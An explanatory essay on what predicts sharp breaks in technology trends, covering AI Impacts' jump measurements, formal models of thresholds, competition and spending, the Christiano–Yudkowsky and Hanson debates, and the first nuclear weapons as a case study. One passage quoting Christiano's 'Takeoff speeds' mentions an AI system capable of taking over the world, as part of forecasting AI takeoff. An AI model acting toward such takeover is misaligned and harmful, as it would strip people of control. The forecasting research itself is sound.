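# What predicts when a technology trend breaks sharply

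## What counts as a sharp break, and five proposed conditions

Technological forecasting means estimating how well machines, materials and methods will perform in the future. Forecasters most often do this by extrapolating from past performance. This works reasonably well because most technologies with long records improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, though the percentage varies greatly between technologies. But a few trends have broken when a single advance improved performance as much as decades or centuries of earlier work had, and forecasts that extended the old trend were badly wrong.

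Five conditions might explain where a trend breaks sharply: a new physical mechanism, a performance measure that few people were trying to improve, low prior investment, few competitors, and the arrival of an ability whose absence had kept a technology out of the record. All five sound plausible. It is harder to say whether any of them separates the trends that break from those that don't, and the answer depends on what counts as a break.

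### Metrics, trends, jumps and rate changes

A metric is a measured quantity of technological performance, such as the fastest crossing of the Atlantic. Any one technology has many metrics. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from the research project AI Impacts, lists eight for the cotton gin, a machine that strips the seeds from cotton. They include the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, and the number of injuries to workers. A new gin might triple a worker's daily output without changing the number of injuries, so whether the gin is a sharp break depends on the metric.

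A trend is the path of the best value of a metric over time. A discontinuity, or jump, is one advance that puts a trend at least ten years ahead of where its past rate would have taken it. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years:

$$\text{size} = \frac{\text{new value} - \text{last value}}{\text{past yearly rate}} - \text{years elapsed}$$

Suppose a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, if a record stands still for a century and one advance then delivers exactly a century's worth of progress, the formula gives zero.

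For a trend that grows by a constant percentage, the same calculation uses doublings. Suppose a metric has doubled every ten years, and an advance multiplies it by eight five years after the last record. Three doublings would normally take thirty years, so the advance is a jump of 25 years. The size of the jump depends heavily on the curve chosen. Katja Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, estimated that the first nuclear weapons represented about 6,000 years of progress measured in doublings, and noted that a straight-line extrapolation would give a far more extreme figure.

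Researchers therefore have to decide what the past rate was. AI Impacts' researchers treated most trends as straight lines or exponentials, leaned towards exponentials in doubtful cases, and reconsidered the choice with each new record. They took the rate as the average between the first and last points of the period they thought relevant. It took two fast steps in a row to change their estimate of the rate. These rules are reasonable, but the result can depend on them. The SS Great Eastern, a giant steamship of 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the earlier ships better.

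First appearances do not count as jumps. The number of scooters of a given make goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress by the formula. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such cases apart because they occur in every metric that starts at zero.

A jump of ten to a hundred years is moderate, and one of at least a hundred years is large. A jump is robust if, in a researcher's judgement, it lies clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. This label is needed because sparse or noisy data can easily produce large jumps. In a series with one data point per century, for example, a point a hundred years ahead of the best-guess curve is not very surprising. AI Impacts measured 88 jumps, of which 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. Grace judged robustness herself.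 In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), she expected many small errors in the data but said she would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the events behind the large robust jumps.

A rate change is a lasting change in a trend's speed of improvement, whereas a jump is a one-time change in its level. According to AI Impacts, the product of bandwidth and distance, a standard measure of telecommunications, doubled every six years before optical fibre and every two years after it, yet the trend contains no jump of even ten years. The Great Eastern was a jump without a rate change. It was far larger than earlier ships, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years. The two often coincide. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp rate change, and in 14 of them at least one such change came together with a jump, though she called this a quick observation that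 needed checking. The distinction matters to forecasters because the effect of a rate change compounds over time, unlike that of a jump.

### Where the question came from

Researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and from the University of California, Berkeley, founded AI Impacts, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported. The project studied sharp breaks in past technology trends because observers disagreed about whether AI capability would jump suddenly or rise gradually. Grace argued in January 2015 that the answer determines which other evidence is worth having, because measurements of the speed of progress and the distance left are much less informative if AI advances abruptly than if it advances by the continuation of existing processes.

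AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014), posted on 31 December 2014, offered bounties of $50 to $500 for good historical examples. The project's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated until 2020, examined how common large jumps are and whether any factors predict where they arise. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from readers, friends and their own searches, and found usable data for 38 trends in 21 areas. They chose these trends because they looked likely to jump, so the share that did is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general.

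Grace judged that ten events caused large, robust jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the SS Great Eastern (1858), the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables (1858 and 1866), the Paris Gun (1918), the first non-stop transatlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge (1931), the first nuclear weapons (1945), the first intercontinental ballistic missile (1957) and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 (1987).

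### The five conditions

A new physical mechanism achieves performance through a different physical process from its predecessors. Every process has a performance limit, which engineers using that process can only approach gradually. A different process may have a far higher limit, and the lowest performance at which it works at all may already exceed the old record. If so, jumps should come with the first working devices of a new kind, and the biggest jumps should come where that minimum is furthest above the record. Jumps that builders achieved with familiar methods would count against this idea, as would new mechanisms that start below the record and pass it slowly. For example, the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship.

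The next proposed condition is that the metric is neglected, meaning that few people try to raise it for its own sake. Easy ways of raising it then go unused, and the record stays well below what existing methods allow. One person with money and a motive can raise the record a long way in a single project. AI Impacts suspects that many record ships and buildings came about like this, with no substantial change in methods or materials. If so, jumps should be concentrated in product features (desirable properties of a usable object that are not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship) rather than in performance proxies (metrics that roughly capture the purpose of the activity, such as cotton ginned per worker per day). AI Impacts did find more jumps in product features. The condition would fail if metrics that many groups try to raise jumped about as often, or if most neglected metrics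 turned out to be as smooth as the rest.

One proposed condition is low prior investment. The first money spent on a problem tends to buy the most progress, so a field that has had little funding still has cheap improvements available, and a sudden large budget can buy decades' worth of them at once. If so, jumps should follow steep rises in spending in fields that had spent little. A jump in a field with long and heavy funding would be evidence against this, as would a poorly funded field that sped up only slightly after a sudden large increase in its budget. There is some disagreement over how to classify such jumps. In the discussion under Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one commenter wanted to separate jumps in spending from jumps in technology, since a forecaster can model budgets directly. Another recalled that several of the jumps in AI Impacts' own collection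 came from surges in spending.

Having few competitors could make sharp breaks more likely because attempts to beat the record come further apart. Where many independent groups work close to the record, someone soon takes any easy gain, and groups have reason to publish once they are ahead. Greenblatt, in *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, thinks this publishing habit has smoothed the record in image recognition. Where there are only one or two builders, years can separate the attempts, and a builder may go far past the old record before any outsider sees the result. Jumps should therefore be common in fields with few competitors and rare in crowded ones. A jump in a crowded field would count against this view, and the flight of 1919 may be an example, because several teams were competing for a newspaper's prize. Long smooth trends under a single builder would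 also count against it.

A threshold capability is an ability a technology must have to enter the record. An aeroplane that cannot cross an ocean has no ocean-crossing speed. It can get faster for years without affecting the record, and those gains all show up at once when it has enough range to cross. Metrics with an entry requirement should therefore jump when a previously excluded technology meets the requirement, provided it already exceeds the record holder on the measured quantity. Newcomers that had improved much faster beforehand but only matched the old record on entry would be evidence against this prediction. If jumps were just as frequent in metrics with no entry requirement, the threshold would not help predict them.

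### Neglect, low spending and scarce competitors

Three of these conditions often occur together and are easy to confuse. Neglect is about what people aim at, investment is about how much money they have already put in, and competition is about how many independent groups are at work.

Neglect of a metric, a lack of competitors and low investment can each occur without the other two, as three invented cases show. A shipping industry with dozens of rival yards can spend heavily while hardly anyone cares about a ship's size for its own sake. A state arsenal with no rival can spend heavily for decades on the range of its missiles. A dozen amateur clubs can race for a speed record with very little money. The investment condition concerns prior spending, so an expensive project can still meet it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars,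 but that was presumably a sharp rise over earlier spending on explosives research.

Here, effort means the people and money aimed directly at raising a given metric. A metric is contested if many well-funded groups are directly trying to raise it. Neglect, low spending and a shortage of competitors are each possible explanations for sharp breaks. A contested metric has none of these conditions, so if its trend stays smooth, that supports all three explanations equally. Only cases where some of the conditions are present and others are absent can show which of them matters.

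### What a test requires

Finding what the ten events have in common is not enough to show what caused them, because a feature common among jumps may be just as common among advances that did not jump.

Suppose, for illustration, that 8 of 10 jumps involved a new physical mechanism, and that 500 other advances produced no jump. If 400 of those 500 also involved a new mechanism, then 8 of the 408 advances with one jumped, as did 2 of the 102 without one. Both rates are about 2 percent, so the condition doesn't help predict jumps. If only 40 of the 500 involved a new mechanism, then 8 of the 48 advances with one jumped (17 percent), compared with 2 of the 462 without one (0.4 percent), and the condition is very useful. The list of jumps is the same in both cases, so testing the condition also requires counting the advances that met it and did not jump.

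Such cases exist, but they attract less attention. One is the MOSFET, a transistor invented in 1959 that controls current with an electric field. A participant in the *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* pointed to William Nordhaus's data on computing, which show almost no change at the time in the rate of progress in computations per dollar. It is debatable whether a new kind of transistor counts as a new physical mechanism. The analyst has to settle the definition before looking at the graph, or cases that don't fit will be left out without anyone noticing.

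The same danger is greater with neglect. AI Impacts set aside metrics that nobody tries to do well on, such as the number of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, which might shoot up if a rich person took an interest. It added that if anyone had already cared about the number, it would not have jumped. That may be so, but if the jump is the evidence that nobody cared, the condition is true by definition. A fair test needs separate evidence of effort, such as budgets, prizes, or people who make a living by beating the record. Counting competitors raises a similar difficulty, because a small firm that overtakes an industry can be counted as alone in its niche or as one of hundreds, depending on where the analyst draws the boundary.

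To help a forecaster, a condition also has to be visible before the jump. In 1985, physicists understood the accepted theory of superconductivity to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, so they would have told a forecaster not to expect a much warmer superconductor. A new mechanism may correctly explain the 1987 jump, but that explanation would not have helped anyone predict it in 1985. The ballistic missile was easier to foresee. Grace argues that someone who noticed rocket speeds climbing faster than aircraft speeds could plausibly have seen the jump coming.

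Even a condition that is visible in advance may indicate where a jump is likely but not when. The average trend in AI Impacts' collection had about one large robust jump per thousand years, so a condition that raised those odds tenfold would still mean only about a 1 percent chance in any given year.

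## Theory: why a trend would jump or stay smooth

Each of the five conditions has a proposed explanation for why it should produce a jump, and three simple models make those explanations precise enough to check. In the two-curve model, a fast-improving newcomer cannot enter the record until it passes some threshold. The competitor model treats rival groups as drawing their results from the same distribution, and calculates how far the best result is ahead of the second best. The effort model describes how quickly money and people use up the easy improvements. All three are crude, but they predict the size of an effect or at least its direction, and in places they contradict what the conditions seem to imply.

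### Two curves and a barrier

Suppose an old technology holds the record and improves by $r$ units a year. A newcomer improves faster, by $s$ units a year, but it cannot enter the record until it reaches a threshold on some other dimension, such as range. It gets there in year $T$. Until then the record shows only the old technology, and in year $T$ it moves up to wherever the newcomer already is. The jump, in years of progress at the old rate, is

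$$\text{jump} = \frac{N(T) - R(T)}{r}$$

where $N(T)$ is the newcomer's level in that year and $R(T)$ is the old technology's. Since $R(T)$ includes the old technology's progress up to year $T$, there are no elapsed years left to subtract.

In an invented example, the record is the fastest speed at which mail has been carried across a strait. In year 0, boats travel at 40 km/h and gain 0.5 km/h a year. Airships travel at only 10 km/h but gain 2 km/h a year, and they cannot yet carry enough fuel for the crossing. Airships match boats at 50 km/h in year 20, but the record keeps rising at the boats' pace because no airship can make the trip. If airships get enough range in year 50, boats travel at 65 km/h by then and airships at 110 km/h. The record rises by 45 km/h at once, which would have taken boats 90 years.

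If the range instead arrives in year 15, airships enter at 40 km/h when boats are doing 47.5, so they don't break the record. They catch up five years later, and from then on the record rises by 2 km/h a year instead of 0.5, without a jump.

If $t^*$ is the year in which the curves cross, and the barrier falls later than that, the formula becomes

$$\text{jump} = \left(\frac{s}{r} - 1\right)(T - t^*)$$

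Airships improve four times as fast as boats, so every year of waiting after year 20 adds three years to the jump. A wait of less than four years produces a ten-year jump, and a wait of about 33 years produces a large discontinuity. The formula also works for exponential trends, with growth rates in place of $r$ and $s$. If a newcomer doubles every 5 years and the record doubles every 20, each year of waiting again adds three years to the jump.

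A threshold capability therefore produces a jump only if the newcomer has already overtaken the record holder under conditions the record doesn't cover. This makes such jumps relatively easy to foresee in principle. Anyone who times airships over short distances can plot their speed alongside the record, and in year 30 can tell that the record will jump by at least 30 years of progress once airships have enough range, though not when that will happen. The first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile are the obvious candidates for this pattern.

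In the model, the barrier falls by itself, but builders can often cross it earlier by accepting worse performance. In year 30 an airship could do 70 km/h and a boat 55. If a builder could get the missing range by loading more fuel and giving up 15 km/h, airships would enter the record at the boats' speed, twenty years earlier than in the model and with no jump. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied this argument to artificial intelligence in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected designers who badly want a system that can learn any kind of task to build one as early as they can, even if it was expensive or slow, so the first such systems would be weak. If builders do behave like this, thresholds should produce big jumps mainly where few people are in a hurry to cross them.

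Some barriers lie on the measured dimension. A device that uses a new physical mechanism may do nothing until every part works, and then perform at some minimum level $m$. The jump is then $(m - R)/r$ years of progress. If boats reach 40 km/h and improve by 0.5 km/h per year, a new device with a minimum of 100 km/h produces a jump of 120 years. Before the jump, the new device has no performance curve to watch, at least not in the same units.

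Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the first nuclear reactor as an example of a jump in his reply to Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the ratio of each generation of neutrons to the one before. After 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 shrinks the population about 22,000-fold, and a factor of 1.001 multiplies it about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky granted that a reactor pile just short of this tipping point existed an hour before the working one, but the earlier piles produced little power. The multiplication factor therefore crept towards 1 while power output stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

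### How far ahead the best of many rivals lands

Suppose $N$ groups work on the same metric, and each produces one result drawn at random from the same distribution. The best result becomes the record. Without the winning group, the runner-up would have set the record, so the gap between their results is the part of the advance that depended on the winning group alone. This gap is a reasonable stand-in for how jumpy the record will be.

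Economists need this gap to work out prices. In one model of competition, the firm with the best product takes the whole market, and it can charge a premium equal to its lead over the next best. Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms*, showed that for large $N$ the expected gap is, up to a constant,

$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{1}{N f(x_N)}$$

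Here $x_N$ is the level that a single draw exceeds with probability $1/N$, and $f(x_N)$ is the density at that level. Out of $N$ draws, about one should land above $x_N$, so the best result is usually near $x_N$, and the second best is near the level that two draws in $N$ exceed. The gap is the distance between those two levels, which is wide if results are sparse in that region and narrow if they are crowded.

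How the gap changes with $N$ therefore depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very good results become rare:

| Distribution of results | Unit | 2 rivals | 10 rivals | 100 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a hard ceiling) | width of the range | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Normal | standard deviation | 1.13 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Exponential | mean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | smallest possible result | 1.33 | 2.84 | 8.87 |

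As the number of rivals grows, the leader's margin almost vanishes if there is a hard ceiling, because everyone ends up close to it, but shrinks very slowly under a normal distribution. (The figure for 100 rivals uses Blom's approximation, which is accurate to the second decimal place at this sample size, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software.) In the pricing model of Gabaix and colleagues, going from 10 firms to 1,000 only halves the premium, and about a third of it remains with a million firms.

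*Exact record and order statistics of random walks via first-passage ideas* (Schehr and Majumdar, 2013) gives the exact distribution of the gap between first and second place, which for exponentially distributed values does not depend on the number of rivals, $N$. An exponential tail falls by the same proportion with each further unit, so the chance of beating the runner-up by one more unit is the same whatever the runner-up's value. By the same formula, the average gap between second and third place is half the average gap between first and second.

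More rivals smooth progress only when outliers are rare, and a Pareto distribution has a much fatter tail. With an exponent of 2, results twice as large are still a quarter as common. Each entrant is another chance at an enormous result, so the gap grows with the square root of $N$, and a hundred times as many rivals makes it ten times as wide.

However, forecasters usually measure an exponential trend in doublings, so they need the gap between the logarithms of the results, and taking logarithms makes the tail thinner. The logarithm of a Pareto variable follows an exponential distribution, so on that scale the gap in the last row of the table no longer grows with the number of rivals and stays at about 0.7 of a doubling. For a lognormal variable, whose logarithm is normal, the gap grows with $N$ in raw units, as Gabaix and colleagues found, but shrinks in doublings. More rivals would widen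 the leader's margin in doublings only if the tail were fatter than any power law, which is an extreme assumption. Extra rivals should therefore usually either smooth an exponential trend a little or have no effect.

Rivals also copy one another, so their results are not independent. *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, a 2019 review, gives a rule of thumb for draws that are correlated only with their near neighbours. The maximum of $N$ such draws behaves like the maximum of a smaller number of independent draws, equal to $N$ divided by the distance over which the correlation persists. Suppose a hundred teams are split into ten camps, and all the teams in a camp use the same method and get the same result. If results are normally distributed, the best camp leads the next by 0.54 standard deviations on average, the same as for ten independent teams. With a hundred independent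 teams, the lead would be 0.36. An observer who counted a hundred separate competitors would therefore expect progress to be smoother than it is. The rule breaks down if everybody's results move together, and no general theory covers that case.

Fresh draws also start from nothing, whereas technology builds on itself. Schehr and Majumdar also report results for many independent random walkers, each adding a random step to its own last position, which is closer to how research groups work. If the steps have a finite variance, both the number of records and the height of the record grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of walkers. Dividing the height by the number of records gives an average advance of about 0.7 standard deviations of a single step. Adding walkers makes records more frequent but doesn't change this average. Each advance does equal fewer years of progress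 at the trend's rate, because the trend is steeper. If the variance is infinite, as it is when rare steps are gigantic, adding walkers can at most double the number of records.

None of this gives much support to the idea that a shortage of competitors causes jumps by itself. It might still contribute through timing, since a lone builder may wait decades between attempts. But elapsed years don't count towards a jump, so a long pause produces one only if the achievable level rose faster during it than the record had been rising before. This is the two-curve model with lack of interest as the barrier.

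### Effort and the supply of cheap improvements

In a September 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky and others, Christiano based the best-known theoretical argument for smooth progress on two premises. The first is that valuable advances usually take a lot of work, which he regarded as a strong regularity in the history of technology. The second is that larger returns attract more workers, which he thought was true of people in general, though a bit less reliably. He thought small ideas rarely have a big effect without much further work, and that the longer people have searched an area, the more confident one can be that doing much better will take a lot of work.

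Simple arithmetic shows how this could smooth a trend. Suppose performance depends only on the total effort ever put into a metric, and a field spends $b$ dollars a year on it. A single project that spends $B$ dollars then moves the field ahead by $B/b$ years. A \$100 million project would add a century of ordinary progress in a field that spends \$1 million a year, but only about five weeks in one that spends \$1 billion. (With diminishing returns, the measured jump is smaller, because the past rate of progress comes from a time when improvements were cheaper.) Christiano's second premise is in effect that $b$ is already large wherever performance is valuable, so no single project is large relative to it.

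*Takeoff speeds* makes a similar argument about AI. If a company can raise enough money to train a system capable of taking over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profitably raised half as much to train a system that could transform the world but not take it over. Someone will therefore have built that less capable system first.

Christiano also argued that most new approaches start out worse than what they will replace and need work to catch up. In a small field, he thought, nobody pays attention until the new approach has overtaken the old one. In a big field, people usually notice well before that and invest a significant fraction of what the old approach receives. His examples included solar power, digital computers and early cars. If he is right, an observer of a big field gets plenty of data on both approaches before the new one pulls ahead. He allowed one exception,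 for private projects that put in something like twenty person-years of work before announcing anything. Insiders see steady progress while outsiders see a jump, though he thought such cases were becoming rarer.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether valuable secrets can survive where many people are looking for them. A "secret" here means important information that few people have and that gives its holder an edge. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, asked whether the Wright brothers had known one. Christiano replied that they knew a bit, but that making something valuable generally takes a great deal of knowledge. In Yudkowsky's summary, Christiano thought there could have been a secret, but only because the aviation industry was tiny and the invention was nearly worthless at first.

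Yudkowsky accepted that achieving anything often takes a lot of work, but denied that progress must therefore be smooth. If an achievement costs \$100 billion, he said, a smooth trend also requires that several parties spend \$10 billion first, and that \$10 billion already buys a good part of the benefit. For that to happen, performance must scale smoothly with spending, with no really large thresholds. He added that core groups of researchers often do not grow well beyond about fifty people, and that a breakthrough does not always have predecessors that could do much of the same job.

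His remark about group size weakens the arithmetic above, which assumed that a dollar buys the same progress whoever spends it. If only a few dozen people can work usefully on the core of a problem, then most of a rich field's budget does not count towards $b$. One unusually good team could then be worth years of the field's useful effort, even in an industry that spends billions.

A design may need to cross a threshold before it performs well. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the ability of a later system with all 20. He asked where to find the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He granted that the Wright brothers built prototypes before their powered Flyer of 1903, but said these were not machines that did the same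 thing 80 percent slower.

Most of these examples don't count against Christiano, though. Cryptocurrency before Bitcoin and powered flight before 1903 were small fields, where his argument permits jumps. A counterexample has to come from a metric that many well-funded groups were already trying to raise. Yudkowsky's better candidates were AI systems such as AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins far better than the field had expected. A weakness of Christiano's position is that an analyst can nearly always describe the winning approach afterwards as a small field within a big one. His claim is testable only if someone defines the field and counts the money in it before seeing who won.

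Christiano's account also gives a reason to expect jumps in neglected metrics. He wrote in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution changes continuously on the narrow metric it optimises but can change extremely rapidly on others, and that features of human technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. He used this to explain why humans are so much better than chimpanzees at building technology, because natural selection had never been selecting for that ability. Yudkowsky objected that this shows only that the curve might be different if somebody were optimising, not what it would look like. He took the human example as evidence that a modest design change can sometimes bring an enormous gain, whether or not anyone was aiming for it. The two readings are compatible, since neglect could explain why no one took the gain earlier and the shape of the underlying problem could explain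 why it was so large.

### Whether innovation comes in lumps

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expects smooth progress for a different reason. Progress is lumpy if it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Hanson says a vast literature on research and innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small innovations. He grants exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

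A sum of many small changes is smooth because no single change moves it much. If the cost of a car depends equally on a hundred parts, and an inventor halves the cost of one of them, the car becomes 0.5 percent cheaper. Other parts improve at other times, and the bumps average out. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, Hanson describes innovation as a whole in the same way, as many small and relatively independent lumps, where even the rare big ones move the overall curve only slightly. He infers that very lumpy progress in any particular future technology is unlikely.

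That inference is weaker than the argument behind it, because the averaging works for broad metrics such as economic output but works less well as a metric narrows to a single device. Hanson himself says individual innovations make a visible difference at a small enough scale, and many of the metrics in AI Impacts' collection, such as the span of the longest bridge, are on that scale.

Even when knowledge accumulates in small pieces, performance can jump if a device needs all the pieces to work. A commenter on Hanson's post about lumpiness pointed out that many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and that none of them alone increased the maximum yield of a nuclear device. Together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons. Yudkowsky's argument about the twentieth insight is similar, and evidence that most ideas are small does not refute it.

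Hanson suggested using citations to measure how lumpy a field's progress is. Bigger advances tend to attract more citations, so a field with unusually lumpy progress should have an unusually unequal distribution of citations. But in most disciplines, the distribution is nearly the same, and roughly lognormal, once each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year. Hanson concluded that fields probably do not differ much in lumpiness. He noted that citations might instead depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, which would give every field the same distribution however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely, but the citation data do not rule it out.

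If the sizes of advances followed a lognormal distribution, as citations do, most advances would be small and a few very large, and the competitor model would apply. With more rivals, the leader's margin would widen when measured in raw units but narrow when measured in doublings.

Hanson also argued that one big advance should hardly change anyone's estimate of how lumpy a field is, just as one big earthquake is little evidence about the distribution of earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He does not consider the question settled, and said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that he would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to performance.

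Hanson thinks changes in the rate of innovation, by contrast, have been extremely lumpy. He counts four in the history of life: natural selection, human culture, farming and industry. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under early culture, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. The exact figures mean little because the events are so few and the data so rough. But they are consistent with the view that broad metrics rarely jump in level, and that rate changes are also rare but matter far more.

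### What the records should show

If barriers cause jumps, data outside the record should show that the newcomer was already performing better than the record holder and improving faster before the jump. The jump should be about as large as the gap between the two, and the record should then keep rising at the newcomer's rate. A jump followed by decades without a new record, like the Great Eastern's in ship size, doesn't fit this explanation.

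It can fit a burst of spending. Suppose a project spends a century's budget at once. The record should jump. If other builders can build on the project's results, the record should then keep rising at about the old rate, or more slowly if improvements are getting harder to find. If they can't, they have to repeat the project's work first, and the record should stay flat until their own total effort catches up. The jump should be larger when the project's budget is larger relative to the field's normal annual spending. On Christiano's account, a new approach in a big field should attract serious money before it takes the record, and shouldn't cause an unusual jump when it does.

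Yudkowsky's thresholds would produce jumps in heavily funded fields too. Nearly complete versions of a technology would perform badly or not at all, even though some underlying quantity, such as a multiplication factor, had been improving for years. To predict the jump, a forecaster would have to know which quantity to watch.

The number of rivals should have only a modest effect. If results are normally distributed, going from 10 groups to 100 cuts the leader's margin over the runner-up by a third. If they are exponentially distributed, the margin doesn't change. If crowded fields have far smoother trends than uncrowded ones, the more likely reason is that they have more money or that more of their people are trying to improve the metric. Separating these causes from the number of rivals would require fields with many poorly funded competitors or a few well-funded ones.

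The best way to test Hanson's argument is to compare two metrics within a single industry, one that adds up many parts and one that depends on a single part. If he is right, the cost of a finished car should move more smoothly than the energy its battery stores per kilogram.

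## Case histories: new physical mechanisms

The first nuclear weapons are the standard example of a new physical mechanism breaking a trend. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. For chemical explosives, this rose from about 0.5 to about 2, or two doublings, over roughly a thousand years. In 1945 the plutonium bomb Fat Man reached about 4,500, which is about eleven more doublings at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier exponential rate, and more than 3,000 years even if the trend leaves out early gunpowder. These figures slightly understate the bomb's effectiveness, because its mass includes the casing and machinery, while the chemical figures cover the explosive alone.

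### Why the first bomb was so powerful

Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons that bind atoms together. Nuclear reactions can release far more energy because they rearrange nuclei, which are held together by much stronger forces. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) compares how much energy various materials store. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on the list, stores 142. The next highest is tritium, the weakest nuclear material listed, at about 580,000. Uranium stores about 80 million. Grace therefore thought it natural that even the worst nuclear weapon anyone could invent would be far more powerful than any chemical explosive.

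The gap in stored energy doesn't guarantee a sharp break in the trend, because a weapon can release far less energy per kilogram than its material stores. Fat Man released about 21,000 megajoules per kilogram of bomb, which is inside the gap but only about one four-thousandth of what the same mass of uranium could supply in principle. A bomb that released a thousandth as much energy per kilogram as Fat Man would have been only four or five times as effective as TNT.

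Cars with turbojet engines can go much faster than cars with piston engines, yet the first ones to take the lead were only slightly faster. Grace used critical mass to explain why nuclear weapons were different. If a nuclear explosive contains too little material, or packs it too loosely, too many neutrons escape and the chain reaction dies out. Making a bomb weaker requires using less material or containing it less well, and beyond a certain point it won't explode at all. Grace argued that even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons every year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then powerful ones.

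Gwern, a pseudonymous writer and researcher, objected in a comment on the post that nuclear weapons can be almost arbitrarily weak. A bomb made of reactor-grade plutonium can fizzle, meaning the chain reaction starts too early and blows the bomb apart before it releases much energy. The American Davy Crockett, a small battlefield weapon, yielded only about ten tons of TNT. Gwern suggested three possible reasons why nobody built such a weapon before 1945: a full-strength bomb was easy enough to make, uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and the military wanted powerful weapons.

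Another commenter accepted the point but thought Grace had meant power per unit of mass. By that measure, the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons. The commenter also asked whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to make. If it is just as hard as a strong one, builders have no reason to start with it.

Arithmetic supports the reply about mass. Fat Man yielded about 20,000 tons of TNT, but a bomb of the same weight would have matched the best chemical explosive with a yield of about nine tons. A fizzle of 200 tons would still have been a jump equal to roughly two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Gwern is right that physics sets no strict minimum on the yield, but a builder would have had to fail almost completely to avoid a large discontinuity.

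A month earlier, Grace (2015) had given critical mass far less weight, concluding in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that it could explain only a tiny part of the discontinuity. She pointed out that older explosives also rely on chain reactions, and that the change was in the kind of energy. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first detonation. Even if bombs had grown stronger gradually over those years, explosives would have made about a thousand years of progress each year.

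Her two posts are compatible. The energy gap and the late discovery explain why explosives improved so much within a decade, and critical mass helps explain why the improvement came in one step. But small steps would probably have produced a large discontinuity too. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) reports that the energy conventional explosives release per unit of mass grew by only 20 percent in the century before 1945. At that pace, an explosive 20 percent better than the last would have represented about a hundred years of progress.

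### Spending as a rival explanation

Progress in explosives was slow until the United States spent a huge amount on them, and then it was very fast. The obvious explanation is that the money caused the jump. Grace estimated that the Manhattan Project cost roughly 1 percent of American output in 1943, spread over a few years, and she was uneasy that, in her account, progress did not depend on this spending.

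Grace suggested several ways the two might be connected. If nuclear weapons can only be powerful, their builders cannot buy a little performance for a little money. She compared this to toothpaste sold only in large buckets: people will pay for a bucket, though they would prefer a small tube. The war also made America willing to pay for speed. Enriching uranium by several methods in parallel took about half the budget, and the project cost much more than later projects in other countries. She still had to accept as a coincidence that physicists discovered fission just before the largest war in history.

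The project's spending explains when the jump happened better than how large it was. Hydrogen, the best chemical fuel on Grace's list, stores about 31 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, so no budget could have produced a chemical explosive 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. But about 90 percent of the spending went on factories and fissile material, so a small budget would have produced no bomb in 1945.

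Later progress also fits a new mechanism better than a one-off burst of spending. After such a burst, progress should stop or return to about its old pace, but relative effectiveness rose from 4,500 to about 5 million by 1960, doubling roughly every eighteen months. However, the United States and its rivals kept spending heavily on nuclear weapons, which weakens this evidence.

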